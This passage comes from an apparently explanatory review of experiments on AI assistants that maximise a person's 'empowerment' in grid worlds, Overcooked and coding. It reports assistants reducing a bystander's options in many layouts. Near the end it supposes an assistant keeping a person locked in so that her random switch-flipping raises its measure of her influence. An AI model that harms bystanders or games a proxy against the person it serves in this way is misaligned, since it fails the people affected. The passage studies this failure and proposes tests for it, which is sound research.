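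The results also depend on the choice of layouts. The program that generates them traps the user behind boxes, but it leaves the bystander able to reach her goal and keeps the remaining boxes off her shortest route. The bystander therefore starts with little to gain from help and more to lose. The researchers acknowledge that the harm requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway wide enough for only one person.

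The revised paper also tests assistants that help the user reach her goal instead of increasing her empowerment. With these, the bystander lost empowerment in 49% to 96% of the layouts, more often than with the assistants that increase the user's empowerment. Taking the user's preferences into account therefore didn't protect the bystander. An assistant with no information about what the bystander wants or can do has no reason to avoid harming the bystander, whichever way it helps the user.

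The obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and her co-authors tried this in the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out. Compared with an assistant that served only the user, this raised the bystander's reward and lowered the user's. According to the main text, the bystander's empowerment increased in 52% of these layouts, but the appendix lists 51, which is 48%. In those 51, her empowerment averaged 2.08% higher than with a random assistant. In the others it averaged 0.59% lower, a difference that was not statistically significant.

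A sum is only one way to combine two people's interests. It allows the assistant to take 1 bit from the bystander if this gives the user slightly more than 1 bit. The revised paper leaves open whose interests the assistant should serve, because that is a question about values, which experiments on a grid can't settle.

### Where are the worthless options?

When control and success rose together, the same obstacle usually stood in the way of both. A block that traps someone in a corner keeps her from most places, including the one where she wants to go. Moving it is a good idea whether the assistant cares about her goal or about how many cells she can reach. To tell these two aims apart, an experiment needs options that a person can control but has no use for, like the seven switches on the wall of the hall. Few of the experiments had many:

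| Experiment | What counts as a different outcome | Worthless options |
|---|---|---|
| Moving blocks, variance | Where the person ends up | Few, since she can only walk |
| Overcooked | The state of the whole kitchen | Some, such as moving dishes from one counter to another |
| Writing code | The text of the program | Many, such as the names of variables |
| User and bystander | Where each person stands | Few, since the estimate ignores the boxes |
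| Language-model agents | The text that the agent reads | Probably many, such as display settings on a website |

In the grid worlds, the researchers excluded most worthless differences by recording only people's positions. The simulated programmers had many trivial choices, but Ellis and colleagues didn't check how often their assistant stopped to let the programmer make one. The language-model agents were trying to complete tasks, so they had little reason to play with the settings.

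The Overcooked experiment comes closest to testing whether empowerment helps people get what they want. The method that succeeded there has an advantage over counting options because it measures the person's influence under her actual behaviour. In the hall, an assistant that maximised this influence would unlock the doors, because she has no influence while she keeps trying a locked one. An assistant that assumed she acted at random, and whose state description included the switches, would free the switches.

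This advantage depends on what she does while locked in. If she flipped switches at random, she could generate up to 3 bits of influence at every step, and the assistant might have a reason to keep the doors locked.

Researchers could test this directly by adding a panel of lights to the grids that Yang and her co-authors used. The user could switch the lights on and off but would get no reward for it, and the assistant would have to choose between clearing the user's path and connecting the panel. The test would compare how often the user reaches her goal with an assistant that simulates random actions, one that learns from her behaviour and one that is given her possible goals. It would need little compute, because training one assistant in one of these grids takes about three minutes on a single graphics card.
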